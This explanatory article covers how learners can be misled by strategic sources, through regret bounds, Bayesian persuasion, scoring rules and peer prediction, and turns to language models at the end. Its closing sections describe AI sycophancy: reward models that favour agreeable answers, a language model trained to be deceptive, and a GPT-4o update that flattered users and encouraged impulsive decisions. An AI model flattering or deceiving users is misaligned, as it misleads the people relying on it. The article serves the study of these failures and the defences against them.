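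So the regret guarantee does limit the harm X can do by betraying the agent to little more than the benefit X has already provided. This protects the agent if the next-best source is good, but a worse alternative lets X mislead the agent for longer. If Y's loss were 0.5 per round instead of 0.1, X would start with a lead of 500 and could mislead the agent for 1,000 rounds before losing that lead.

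### Policy regret

The comparison with "the best fixed reviewer" is also flawed because it adds up the losses each reviewer actually had, even though a strategic reviewer might have behaved differently if the assistant had chosen differently.

Suppose Y now has a loss of 0.5 every round, the assistant follows Y for 1,000 rounds, and X is either loyal or treacherous. A loyal X is accurate whenever the assistant followed it in the previous round, and wrong otherwise. A treacherous X does the opposite.

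| | Loyal X | Treacherous X |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's loss from following Y | 500 | 500 |
| X's recorded loss while the assistant followed Y | About 1,000 | About 0 |
| Loss if the assistant had always followed X | About 0 | About 1,000 |
| Ordinary regret | 0 | About 500 |
| Policy regret | About 500 | 0 |

With the loyal reviewer, ordinary regret is zero although the assistant has missed a nearly perfect adviser. With the treacherous one, X's excellent record was meant to win trust that X could then exploit, so the assistant made the better choice even though its ordinary regret is large.

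Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari defined policy regret in 2012 to deal with such cases. Let $\ell_t(a_1, \dots, a_t)$ be the loss in round $t$, which may depend on everything the learner has done so far. Then

$$\text{ordinary regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(a_1,\dots,a_t) - \min_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},a)$$

$$\text{policy regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(a_1,\dots,a_t) - \min_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(a,\dots,a).$$

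The first comparison changes one choice at a time and keeps the history, while the second replaces the whole history, including how the sources would have reacted to it.

No learner can guarantee low policy regret against every possible source. Suppose the assistant can't tell which of two cases it is in. In the first, following X in the first round makes every later round go well, and following Y makes every later round go badly. In the second, the reverse is true. However the assistant chooses, in one of the two cases it has at least an even chance of ruining every later round.

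Arora, Dekel and Tewari showed that the problem becomes manageable if sources react only to a limited number of recent rounds. The learner can then follow one source for a long block of rounds, see how it behaves when followed, and treat the block as a single trial. This slows learning. A regret bound of order $\sqrt T$ becomes a policy regret bound of order $T^{2/3}$, which over a million rounds means 10,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants. The blocks also have to be long compared with the source's memory, because a source that waits 1,000 rounds before it lies will look honest in any shorter block.

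### Bayesian persuasion

A source can also benefit from a learner's trust without breaking it. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's 2011 theory of Bayesian persuasion explains how. *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (Chen and Lin, 2023) works through the theory's standard example with numbers.

A prosecutor wants a judge to convict every defendant. The judge wants to convict only the guilty, who make up 30% of defendants, and will convict anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. The prosecutor knows who is guilty. The judge acquits everybody if the prosecutor says nothing, and convicts 30% if the prosecutor reveals everything.

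The prosecutor does best by announcing a rule in advance and keeping to it: call every guilty defendant "guilty", and also call 3/7 of the innocent ones "guilty". When the judge hears "guilty", the probability of guilt is

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7 \times 3/7} = 0.5.$$

That is just enough to convict, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants, although only 30% are guilty. The judge knows the rule and applies Bayes' theorem correctly, yet reaches the right verdict only 70% of the time. Acquitting everybody would do as well, so only the prosecutor benefits from the information.

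When the probability of guilt is exactly 50%, the judge could just as well acquit. Chen and Lin point out that the prosecutor can avoid this risk and lose few convictions by being slightly more honest. If the prosecutor accuses 40% of the innocent defendants, about 52% of the accused are guilty, and the judge still convicts 58% of all defendants.

The scheme works only if the prosecutor can commit to it. Once the judge believes accusations, the prosecutor would like to accuse everybody, and a judge who expects that will ignore the prosecutor. But if the judge hears thousands of cases, eventually finds out who was guilty, and keeps a record of how often accusations were right, the prosecutor no longer has to promise anything. A judge who goes by the record will convict if 52% of accusations have turned out to be right.

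Let $U^*$ be the most a sender can earn per round by committing to a rule that the receiver knows. Lin and Chen (2024) prove in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* that, for a broad class of problems, a sender who uses one fixed rule throughout can earn nearly $U^*$ from a no-regret learner. The shortfall is of order $\sqrt{\text{regret}/T}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. The sender needs to know only how fast the learner's regret falls, not which algorithm it runs. Keeping a record of a source therefore protects the learner from one that always lies, but it also gives a source a way to make its half-truths credible.

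### Exploiting a learner's long memory

Lin and Chen show that a sender who changes the rule partway through can sometimes earn far more than $U^*$ against mean-based learners, a class that includes multiplicative weights. For each message, such a learner keeps a running total of what each action would have earned after that message. If one action's total falls more than $\gamma T$ behind another's, the learner chooses the lagging action with probability below $\gamma$, where $\gamma$ shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows.

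Their example has two states and three actions. In the purchasing version below, supplier A is better in half the weeks and supplier B in the other half. Only the reviewer knows which supplier is better in a given week. The assistant can also order from supplier C, with no gain or loss.

| | Order from A | Order from B | Order from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | Assistant +0.1, reviewer 0 | Assistant −1, reviewer 0 | Assistant 0, reviewer −2 |
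| B is better | Assistant −1, reviewer 0 | Assistant +1, reviewer 0 | Assistant 0, reviewer +2 |

(Lin and Chen's table gives the reviewer −2 when the assistant orders from B and A is better. Their proof uses 0, and the scheme fails with −2.)

The reviewer wants the assistant to choose C in weeks when B is better. A fully informed assistant would choose C only if it thought B was no more likely than A to be the better supplier, and then the reviewer would gain nothing on average, so $U^*$ is 0.

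The reviewer can do better against a mean-based learner by naming the better supplier for the first 5,000 weeks and the worse one for the next 5,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the assistant always picks the action with the highest total for the message it has just heard.

| Message and date | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer names A, after 5,000 weeks | 250 | −2,500 | 0 |
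| Reviewer names A, after 10,000 weeks | −2,250 | 0 | 0 |
| Reviewer names B, after 5,000 weeks | −2,500 | 2,500 | 0 |
| Reviewer names B, after 10,000 weeks | −2,250 | 0 | 0 |

After the switch, the reviewer names A only when B is better. The assistant orders from A and loses 1 each time, so A's total falls from 250 to zero after 250 such weeks. B would now be the right choice, but its total is still about −2,250 from the honest period. So the assistant turns to C for the remaining 2,250 weeks when the reviewer names A, and the reviewer earns 2 in each. When the reviewer names B, the assistant keeps ordering from B until the end, because it takes 2,500 losses to wipe out 2,500 gains.

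The reviewer earns 4,500 in all, or 0.45 per week. In the theorem, as the number of rounds grows, the assistant's payoff (here 0.1) shrinks towards zero and the reviewer's weekly earnings approach 0.5.

Learners that follow the record exactly are even easier to exploit. In another of Chen and Lin's examples, a sender wants a receiver to guess wrong about two equally likely states. The sender makes the states behind one message alternate between good and bad, starting with good. Before each good state the record is tied, so the receiver guesses at random. Before each bad state the record leans towards good, so the receiver guesses wrong every time. The receiver is wrong in 3/4 of these rounds, and in 5/8 of all rounds, instead of half. Multiplicative weights resists this trick if its learning rate is small, because a lead of one then hardly affects its choice, but it doesn't resist the slow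 version in the same way.

### Swap regret

The assistant's regret in the supplier example is zero. For each message, it earned a total of 0 over the weeks when it received that message, and repeating any single action in all those weeks would not have earned more. To see its mistake, the assistant has to look at the 2,250 weeks in which the reviewer named A and it chose C. B would have earned 1 in each of those weeks.

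Swap regret measures mistakes of this kind. Write $s_t$ for the message in round $t$, $a_t$ for the learner's action and $v_t(a)$ for what action $a$ would have earned. In this setting, ordinary regret compares the learner with the best rule $d$ that assigns one action to each message. Swap regret lets the rule depend on the learner's own choice as well:

$$\text{regret} = \max_d \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[v_t(d(s_t)) - v_t(a_t)\big]$$

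$$\text{swap regret} = \max_d \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[v_t(d(s_t, a_t)) - v_t(a_t)\big].$$

A no-swap-regret learner is one whose swap regret per round goes to zero against any sender. It can't keep choosing C when B is plainly better, however bad B's past record is.

Lin and Chen prove that a sender can earn at most $U^*$ plus an amount of order $\text{swap regret}/T$ from such a learner, even if the sender knows the algorithm and changes tactics every round. Their proof treats the sender's message and the learner's choice as one longer message. Given that longer message, the learner's choice is almost the best available. A sender who committed to a fixed rule using the longer messages could therefore earn nearly as much as one who changed tactics over time, and no fixed rule earns more than $U^*$.

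This protection doesn't weaken the learner's guarantee very much. With $|A|$ actions and $|S|$ messages, Lin and Chen bound regret by order $\sqrt{|A||S|T}$ and swap regret by order $|A|\sqrt{|S|T}$. The second bound is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{|A|}$, which is about 1.7 for three suppliers and 10 for a hundred.

The no-swap-regret guarantee, like the ordinary no-regret one, covers only the scores that the learner sees. The cap also assumes that the learner has no private information. Lin and Chen cite earlier work on auctions and other games in which a sender exploits no-swap-regret learners who have some. Most importantly, the cap is $U^*$, which in the courtroom means convicting twice as many people as are guilty. Low swap regret protects the judge from a prosecutor who changes tactics, but not from one who steadily mixes true and false accusations.

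A judge who discounts the prosecutor can do better. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) studies a receiver whose belief moves only a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the starting belief to the one the evidence supports. To raise this judge's belief in guilt from 30% to 50%, the prosecutor's accusations have to justify a belief of $0.3 + 0.2/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.7$, that is about 59%. The prosecutor can then accuse only 30% of the innocent defendants, and the judge is right 79% of the time instead of 70%. With $\alpha$ at about 0.29, the prosecutor has to tell the truth about every defendant. Below that, no accusation can persuade the judge, who goes back to acquitting everybody.

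The judge can't rely on keeping $\alpha$ secret. Pan and colleagues give the sender a method for learning it that starts with very convincing evidence and gradually weakens it. Evidence that is stronger than necessary slightly reduces the sender's payoff, while evidence that is too weak wastes the whole opportunity. The sender's total loss from not knowing $\alpha$ over $T$ rounds grows only as $\log\log T$, which barely increases between 10,000 rounds and a million. Their receiver never changes its rule, so the result doesn't cover a receiver that becomes more sceptical when it notices the evidence getting weaker.

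### Forgetting old evidence

The simplest answer to a long betrayal is a shorter memory. Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth's fixed-share method, from 1998, adds one step to multiplicative weights. After each update, every source gives up a small fraction $\alpha$ of its weight, and the learner divides the total equally among all $N$ sources:

$$w_i \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,w_i + \frac{\alpha}{N}.$$

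No source's weight can then fall below $\alpha/N$, so a neglected source can recover quickly.

In the example with reviewers X and Y, take $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0.5$. During X's thousand perfect rounds, Y's weight settles at about 9% rather than vanishing. When X starts to mislead, Y's weight overtakes X's after 5 rounds instead of 111. The assistant's total loss over 2,000 rounds is about 128, compared with 202 without sharing and 100 for a perfectly timed switch.

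If X had stayed perfect for all 2,000 rounds, fixed share would have lost about 19 by continuing to listen to Y, while ordinary multiplicative weights would have lost 1.4. With fixed share, X can also regain half of the assistant's trust in fewer than 50 accurate rounds, even after misleading it for a long time, and then mislead it again. Fixed share's guarantee is relative to the best sequence of sources with a limited number of switches, and it becomes useless if the best source keeps changing.

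### Influence that a source has to earn

In 2007, Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami designed the influence limiter for recommendation systems, where one person can create hundreds of fake accounts. It limits the total harm a source can do:

1. Each source starts with a small reputation $R$.
2. When a source reports, the learner moves its forecast a fraction $\beta$ of the way towards the report, where $\beta$ is $R$ or 1, whichever is smaller.
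3. When the truth arrives, the learner adds to $R$ the amount $\beta\,(\ell_{\text{before}} - \ell_{\text{report}})$. Here $\ell_{\text{before}}$ is the loss of the forecast before the source reported, and $\ell_{\text{report}}$ is the loss of the report itself.

If losses lie between 0 and 1, a source can lose at most $\beta$ in one round, so its reputation never becomes negative. If the loss function is also convex, as squared error is, the source helps the learner at least as much as its reputation grows. Over all rounds, then, a source's net harm can't exceed its starting reputation. A thousand fake accounts that start at 0.01 each can do at most 10 in total net harm, and a thousand that start at 0.001 can do at most 1.

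Low starting reputations limit the influence of honest newcomers. Suppose the assistant follows Y by default and X starts at 0.01. X improves on Y by 0.1 per round, so X's reputation grows by 10% each round and takes 49 rounds to reach 1. In that time, the assistant misses about 3.8 of the 4.9 total improvement X offers. If X starts at 0.001 instead, the assistant misses about 6. Making the starting reputation ten times lower therefore helps defend against fake accounts while adding only about 2.2 to the missed improvement.

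It's a weaker defence against patient sources. After 1,000 accurate rounds, X has a reputation of about 96 and can do about 96 in harm before losing it, almost as much as under multiplicative weights. The net harm is still at most 0.01, because X's accurate reports had already prevented about that much harm. If the betrayal itself matters, the learner could cap reputation at 1, which would limit the harm to 1. But then a reviewer with a perfect record would lose nine-tenths of their influence after one error that did 0.9 more harm than Y's report.

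### Longer and longer blocks

Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits*, give participants no credit for past success. In their model, $n$ honest learners each look for the best of $K$ options, such as restaurants. Each learner tries only a few options at a time and occasionally asks another randomly chosen participant to recommend one. The other $m$ participants are malicious and can recommend anything.

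If a recommendation made at time $t$ turns out badly, the learner ignores whoever made it until time $t^2$. Someone who gives bad advice in round 10 can't advise that learner again until round 100. If they give bad advice again in round 100, they are blocked until round 10,000. Early blocks are short because honest learners also make mistakes while they have little data, and the group needs their advice later.

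Ignoring common factors, a learner working alone with $K$ options has regret of order $K$. If $n$ learners share recommendations and all are honest, this falls to $K/n$. Vial and colleagues prove that a single malicious participant is enough to raise it back to $K$ under an earlier method that never blocks anyone. With blocking and $m$ malicious participants, it is $m + K/n$ or $K$, whichever is smaller. For 100 options and 20 honest learners, these figures are 100 for a learner working alone, 5 for sharing with no malicious participants, and 10 for sharing with 5 malicious participants and blocking.

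The result holds even if the malicious participants collude, watch everything the honest ones do, or give good advice for a long time first. Building credibility gains them nothing, because the learner tests each recommended option for itself, and a bad recommendation has the same consequence no matter how many good ones came before it. Vial and colleagues compare the method to the rules of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, which suggest suspensions of 7, 30 and 365 days for successive violations.

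This works because the learners can see their own results and the best option never changes. If the best option could change, an honest adviser whose information was out of date in round 1,000 would have to wait until round 1,000,000 to correct it. Blocks also don't stop a participant who can return under a new name.

### Large orders

Forgetting, earned influence and blocks all take effect only after a source's first lie, and the enemy in Sobel's model may need to lie only once. Suppose the company places 1,000 orders of size 1 and then one of size 100. If the assistant counts every order equally, X's perfect record on the small orders gives X nearly all the weight on the large one.

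The assistant can instead measure losses in money, dividing each by the size of the largest order it expects. X's lead over Y on a small order is then 0.001 rather than 0.1, and adds up to 1 over the thousand orders. With $\eta = 0.5$, X has 62% of the weight when the large order arrives. An honest X would deserve more weight, so the assistant loses some good advice. But the company can afford to inspect a sample before it buys an order of that size.

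## Rules that make honest reporting pay

Caps and blocks limit the harm a dishonest source can do. The learner can also give sources a reason to be honest by choosing a rule under which they gain the most influence by telling the truth.

Suppose each reviewer gives a probability that the next delivery will pass inspection, and the company inspects every delivery.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report what they really believe. The standard example is the quadratic loss $(q-y)^2$, where $q$ is the reported probability and $y$ is 1 if the delivery passes and 0 if it fails. A reviewer who believes the chance of a pass is $p$ expects a loss of

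$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

The reviewer can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when $q = p$. A reviewer who believes 0.4 but says 0.6 to please an optimistic assistant adds 0.04 to their expected loss.

Absolute error isn't a proper scoring rule. A reviewer who believes the probability of a pass is 0.6 expects an absolute error of 0.48 from reporting 0.6, but only 0.40 from reporting 1. ESA uses absolute errors, so it would reward exaggeration if the outcomes were simply pass or fail.

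### From scores to influence

A proper score isn't enough if reviewers care about their influence. Freeman and colleagues show that multiplicative weights can reward a false report even when it uses quadratic loss. In a version of their example, ten reviewers start with equal weights. Nine say the delivery will certainly fail, and the tenth believes it has a 0.5 chance of passing. With $\eta = 0.5$, the tenth reviewer can expect these shares of the total weight in the next round:

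| Tenth reviewer's report | Multiplicative weights | Linear update (below) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (honest) | 11.42% | 11.13% |
| 0.62 | 11.48% | 11.06% |
| 0.80 | 11.34% | 10.72% |

Under multiplicative weights, the tenth reviewer's best report is about 0.62. If the delivery passes, the other nine lose weight, so a good score earns the tenth reviewer a larger share of what remains. The reviewer therefore gains by overstating the chance that it passes. This exaggerates its disagreement with the others rather than flattering them, but the assistant still gets a false report.

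The problem is much worse if the learner follows whoever has the best score. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 0.5. Alice says 0.5, Bob says 0.9 and Charlie says 0.1. Alice is the best forecaster but can't win, because Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't. She would raise her chance of winning from zero to one half by reporting 0 or 1. The winner of a 2017 basketball forecasting competition on the website Kaggle admitted to skewing their predictions.

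Freeman and colleagues' solution is to make influence a linear function of the score. If $\bar\ell_t$ is the average loss in round $t$, weighted by the sources' current weights, their update is

$$w_{i,t+1} = w_{i,t}\left[1 - \eta\,(\ell_{i,t} - \bar\ell_t)\right].$$

The weights still sum to 1, so the learner doesn't have to divide by a total that depends on the outcome. Each unit of loss lowers source $i$'s weight by the same amount, $\eta w_{i,t}(1-w_{i,t})$, whether the delivery passes or fails. The other sources' losses add an amount that source $i$ can't control. The source therefore maximises its expected weight by minimising its expected loss, which it does by reporting its true belief. The rule comes from a betting scheme in which each source stakes a fraction $\eta$ of its influence, and the sources share the pool in proportion to their stakes, adjusted for how well they did.

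The regret is at most $2\sqrt{T \ln N}$, or about 96 for $N = 10$ reviewers and $T = 1{,}000$ orders. This regret is measured against the best reviewer's true beliefs, whereas the usual guarantee covers only what the reviewers chose to report. But rewarding honesty may increase regret. With quadratic loss and honest reports, a learner that averages the forecasts with exponential weights can have regret of order $\ln N$, which doesn't grow with $T$. Freeman and colleagues left open whether a rule that rewards honesty can match that.

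They tested the linear update on forecasts of American football games from a contest run by FiveThirtyEight. In the 2018–2019 season, 302 of the 15,702 participants made a prediction for all 267 games, and they drew random groups from these participants. The linear update had almost the same regret as a variant of multiplicative weights that multiplies each weight by $1-\eta\ell$, but the exponential version did better than both. The following season gave similar results. Because every method received the same recorded forecasts, the test measures how much worse the linear rule performs when reports stay the same, but can't show how much more honest the forecasters would have been under that rule.

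For a learner that sees only the report of the source it follows, Freeman and colleagues proved a regret bound of order $T^{2/3}(N\ln N)^{1/3}$. Zimmert and Marinov (2024), in *Incentive-compatible Bandits*, lowered it to about $\sqrt{NT}$ while keeping the update linear. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this reduces the bound from 1,000 to 316 for ten sources and 10,000 rounds.

### Sources that plan ahead

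The linear update makes honesty optimal for a source that cares only about the next round. A source that looks further ahead can gain by misreporting, though not by much. In Freeman and colleagues' example, a forecaster with one rival believes the first event has probability 0.7 and expects to do much better than the rival in the second round. Influence grows fastest when the two have equal weights, so the forecaster wants to avoid a large change in weight in the first round. Reporting 0.699 instead of 0.7 makes that change slightly smaller and, with $\eta = 0.5$, raises the forecaster's expected influence after the second round by about one part in a million.

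Frongillo and colleagues show that a family of standard learning rules comes close to rewarding honesty, even for sources that plan ahead. Under these rules, any report too far from a source's belief is worse for that source than some other report, whatever the other sources say. The family includes multiplicative weights, for which the distance a source can profitably stray from its belief shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$. The trick in the table worked because the learning rate there, 0.5, is very high. At the rate that suits ten reviewers and a thousand orders, about 0.048, the tenth reviewer's best report falls from 0.62 to 0.51. Regret against the sources' true beliefs remains of order $\sqrt{T\ln N}$.

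Exact honesty took longer. Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, give the first no-regret rule under which an honest report strictly maximises a source's chance of selection in every future round. It uses a lottery with penalties. Before each new order, the assistant does the following:

1. For each past order, it picks one reviewer at random.
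2. If that reviewer's loss on the order was $\ell$, it gives them a penalty point with probability $\frac12 + \frac{\ell}{4}$.
3. It follows the reviewer with the fewest points, breaking ties at random.

The assistant draws new penalties every time. At most one reviewer can get a point for each order, so the value of avoiding a point doesn't depend on how the others did on that order. If every reviewer faced a separate draw, that value would depend on how the others did, and honesty would no longer always be optimal.

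The regret is of order $\sqrt{TN}\log T$. For 10,000 orders, ignoring constants and the $\log T$, that is 316 with ten reviewers and 1,000 with a hundred, compared with 152 and 215 for $\sqrt{T\ln N}$. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that any exactly truthful rule must have regret of at least $\sqrt{TN}$, but they haven't proved it. If the learner sees only the chosen source's report, their bound is of order $T^{2/3}N^{1/3}\log T$.

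The guarantee also requires each source to believe that the rounds are independent, including the other sources' reports. Suppose a reviewer thinks that a rival who does badly on the first order will do badly all year, and that a rival who does well will be unbeatable. The reviewer can win only in the first case, so the best first report is the one that suits that case. The independence assumption could easily fail in purchasing, since a supplier with a faulty machine will send bad goods for weeks. A source can gain little by misreporting under the simpler rules, so a company would probably do better to use those rules, which have lower regret, and accept approximate honesty.

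### Following several sources

A learner may want a panel of $m$ sources instead of one. It could treat each possible panel as a single source and use the linear update, but this would be slow because a hundred reviewers can form more than 75 million panels of five. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (Sadeghi and Fazel, 2023) offers two faster methods.

The first adds random noise to each source's total loss and picks the $m$ lowest. If the noise follows a Laplace distribution, which has fatter tails than a bell curve, a source's best report is within $2/(\eta-2)$ of its belief. Here $\eta$ is the scale of the noise, so a larger value makes the learner less sensitive. At the recommended scale for choosing five of a hundred sources, the bound is 0.26 over 284 events and 0.04 over 10,000, so the guarantee of approximate honesty is weak over a short run.

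The second method runs $m$ copies of the linear update, one for each place on the panel. Sources that care about the next round do best by being exactly honest, but the method's regret bound is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt m$. The method also works when the learner needs only one good forecast on the panel, though its regret is then measured against a fixed fraction of what the best panel could achieve.

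The two methods had similar regret on forecasts of the 284 football games in the 2022–2023 season. Sadeghi and Fazel simulated dishonesty under the first method by adding random errors to real forecasts. A forecaster who chose the errors deliberately could have done more damage.

### Sources that want a particular decision

All these rules reward sources with influence, so they discourage flattery only when the flatterer's goal is influence. A reviewer whose brother-in-law works for supplier B wants orders to go to B, and may be willing to give up influence to make that happen.

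Suppose this reviewer has 30% of the weight, and everyone believes that B's next delivery has a 0.5 chance of passing. The assistant uses the weighted average forecast for B and knows that A's deliveries pass 60% of the time. If the reviewer reports 0.9, the average rises from 0.50 to 0.62, and B gets the order. With the linear update and $\eta = 0.048$, each lie lowers the reviewer's weight by an expected 0.16 percentage points. The reviewer can repeat the lie for about 33 orders before their weight falls below 25%, which is too low for the lie to get B the order.

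The learning rate has to be low to keep regret low, so a source loses little influence with each lie. This also helps a source that builds trust in order to exploit it later. To deter such sources, a rule has to account for what they gain from the decision itself, as strategyproof methods for training AI systems on human feedback aim to do.

The rules also need outcomes, and for many questions no outcome ever arrives.

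### Scoring reports against other reports

Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, scores a source's report by how well it predicts another source's report. It assumes that two honest sources will tend to agree because both have seen evidence of the same truth.

Simply paying reviewers to match each other doesn't work. Suppose everyone starts 80% sure that supplier A is better, and each reviewer has independent evidence that points to the better supplier 75% of the time. A reviewer with evidence for B still thinks there is a 54% chance that an honest colleague has evidence for A, so naming A is more likely to match.

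Miller and colleagues' method corrects for this. It turns each report into a forecast of what a colleague will say, and pays the reviewer according to a proper scoring rule. A report of "B" becomes a 54% forecast that the colleague will say "A", and a report of "A" becomes a 71% forecast. A reviewer with evidence for B believes the chance is 54%, so her expected payment is higher by $(0.71-0.54)^2$, or about 0.03, if she honestly reports "B". Calculating these forecasts requires knowing everyone's starting belief and the quality of their evidence.

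The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, removes that requirement. Each reviewer names a supplier and also predicts what share of the reviewers will name each one. An answer earns

$$\ln\frac{\text{actual share of reviewers who gave it}}{\text{average predicted share}},$$

where the average is a geometric one. The method thus rewards answers that are more common than people expected. (A separate payment rewards accurate predictions.)

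Reviewers with evidence for B predict a larger share of "B" answers than reviewers with evidence for A do. If B is better, 75% of honest reviewers will name it, but the average prediction is only 41%. Across both possibilities, a reviewer with evidence for B expects to earn 0.11 by naming B and to lose 0.29 by naming A. Prelec's original version needs a very large number of reviewers to guarantee that honest answers earn more, but later versions work with three or more.

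### When everyone knows the learner's opinion

Honesty is an equilibrium under these methods, so each source does best by being honest if the others are. But according to *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016), the original method also has dishonest equilibria, which often give sources higher scores than truth-telling. In the example, if all the reviewers ignore their evidence and name A, each scores 0.92 out of 1, compared with an average of 0.78 for honesty. The answer the assistant favours is an obvious one for sources to agree on.

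Later methods make it unprofitable to give the same answer every time. One compares reports across many orders, paying a reviewer 1 for agreeing with a colleague about the same order and subtracting the chance that their answers would agree on two different orders. If everyone always names A, the two amounts cancel. If each supplier is better half the time, honest reviewers agree with probability $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.625$ on the same order and 0.5 on different orders, so they earn 0.125 on average.

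This method still rewards flattery. Suppose the assistant leans towards A on half the orders and B on the other half, and every reviewer echoes it. The reviewers then agree on every order but on only half of the mismatched pairs, so each earns 0.5, four times what they would earn for honesty, without having to look at the goods. They echo the assistant to match one another, whereas Prendergast's employees are trying to match the boss.

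Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that this problem is general. They study sources that can coordinate on an easy-to-observe signal, such as the length of an essay they are supposed to grade. A method that uses only the reports, without prior information about how the signals behave, can't guarantee that the honest equilibrium gives sources the highest reward, because it can't distinguish the intended signal from the easy one. They also note that experiments on whether people report honestly under peer prediction have had mixed results, and that participants in one of them colluded on uninformative answers.

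A popular alternative pays sources for the mutual information between their reports, a measure of how much one report reveals about the other. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) explains that this rewards honesty because distorting a source's evidence can only reduce the information in it. But that argument doesn't cover an echo, which replaces the evidence with something the sources share more closely.

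The learner does have one advantage over a teacher grading essays, which is that it knows its own opinion. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, developed a method for a similar problem, in which crowd workers copy their answers from a language model. The requester asks a language model the same questions, and compares workers only across questions where the model gave the same answer. The assistant can do this with its own leaning. If that leaning is right 70% of the time, the payments become:

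| What all the reviewers do | Comparing all orders | Comparing only orders with the same leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Report their evidence | 0.125 | 0.105 |
| Echo the assistant | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always name A | 0 | 0 |

This works only if the assistant compares orders on the signal that the reviewers share. If they all copy the supplier's brochure, knowing the assistant's leaning won't help much. Zhang and colleagues found that answers from language models usually remained correlated even after accounting for another answer from the same model. Human answers were even more strongly correlated, which is enough to catch workers who copy or guess on some questions. Catching workers who do the work and then blend their result with the copied answer may require substantial checking against ground truth.

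Gao and colleagues recommend using audits instead. The company runs a trusted test on a random share of orders and pays the reviewer 1 if the report matches the test. For untested orders, it pays a fixed amount. In the example, an honest reviewer matches the test 75% of the time and an echo matches it 70% of the time. If looking at the goods costs the reviewer 0.01, an honest reviewer comes out ahead of an echo when the company tests more than 20% of orders, whatever the other reviewers do.

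If the company instead used the ordinary agreement payment on untested orders, it would have to test more than 91% of all orders to make honesty pay better than a group echo, because the tests would have to outweigh the reward for echoing. Gao and colleagues prove that the simpler scheme needs fewer tests than every peer-prediction method they knew of that fits their setting.

Peer prediction may still be useful where trusted tests are scarce. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) used it to score language models. A separate and possibly much weaker model estimates how likely model A's answer is before and after seeing model B's answer. Model B's score is the natural logarithm of the second estimate divided by the first. If B's answer raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.8, B scores 0.47.

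The researchers used these scores to retrain a model with 8 billion parameters that earlier training had made deceptive. The retrained model regained most of its lost truthfulness, although the scoring model was about 60 times smaller. When small models instead judged the answers directly, they did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Qiu and colleagues also prove that honesty is the equilibrium with the highest reward if the models start with the same beliefs. But they assume that each model's report depends only on its own private answer, so the proof doesn't cover a group of models that can all see what the user wants to hear.

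## What happens when the learner is a language model

A language model learns from sources at two stages. During training, developers adjust it to produce answers that people rate highly. After release, it reads documents and consults other AI agents, and its answers depend on how much weight it gives each.

### From ratings to a reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train on ratings, raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second network that gives every answer a score. If two answers have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the reward model predicts that a rater will choose the first with probability

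$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}.$$

The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, note that this method pools the raters' choices anonymously. The reward model therefore has no trust weights and can't learn that one rater is more reliable than another. Every comparison counts equally, so the raters who submit the most have the most influence.

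Suppose a user's question contains a mistake, and one answer corrects it while the other goes along with it. Experts supply 20% of the comparisons and choose the correction 90% of the time. Everyone else chooses the agreeable answer 70% of the time. The agreeable answer wins $0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.7$, or 58%, of the comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher by $\ln(0.58/0.42)$, or about 0.32. More ratings from the same mix of people would only make this estimate more precise. The correction would score higher if the experts had more than a third of the weight.

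Training then exaggerates the preference. Developers usually add a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model. The best policy under that penalty multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by $e^{0.32/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the odds start even, the trained model gives the agreeable answer about 96% of the time, although it won only 58% of the comparisons.

The raters in this example have a contextual bias towards answers that agree with the user, so the model learns to flatter its users even though the raters don't flatter the model. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that real preference data contain this bias. Answers that matched a user's views were more likely to be preferred in comparisons, and both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

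### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made this problem worse. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions.

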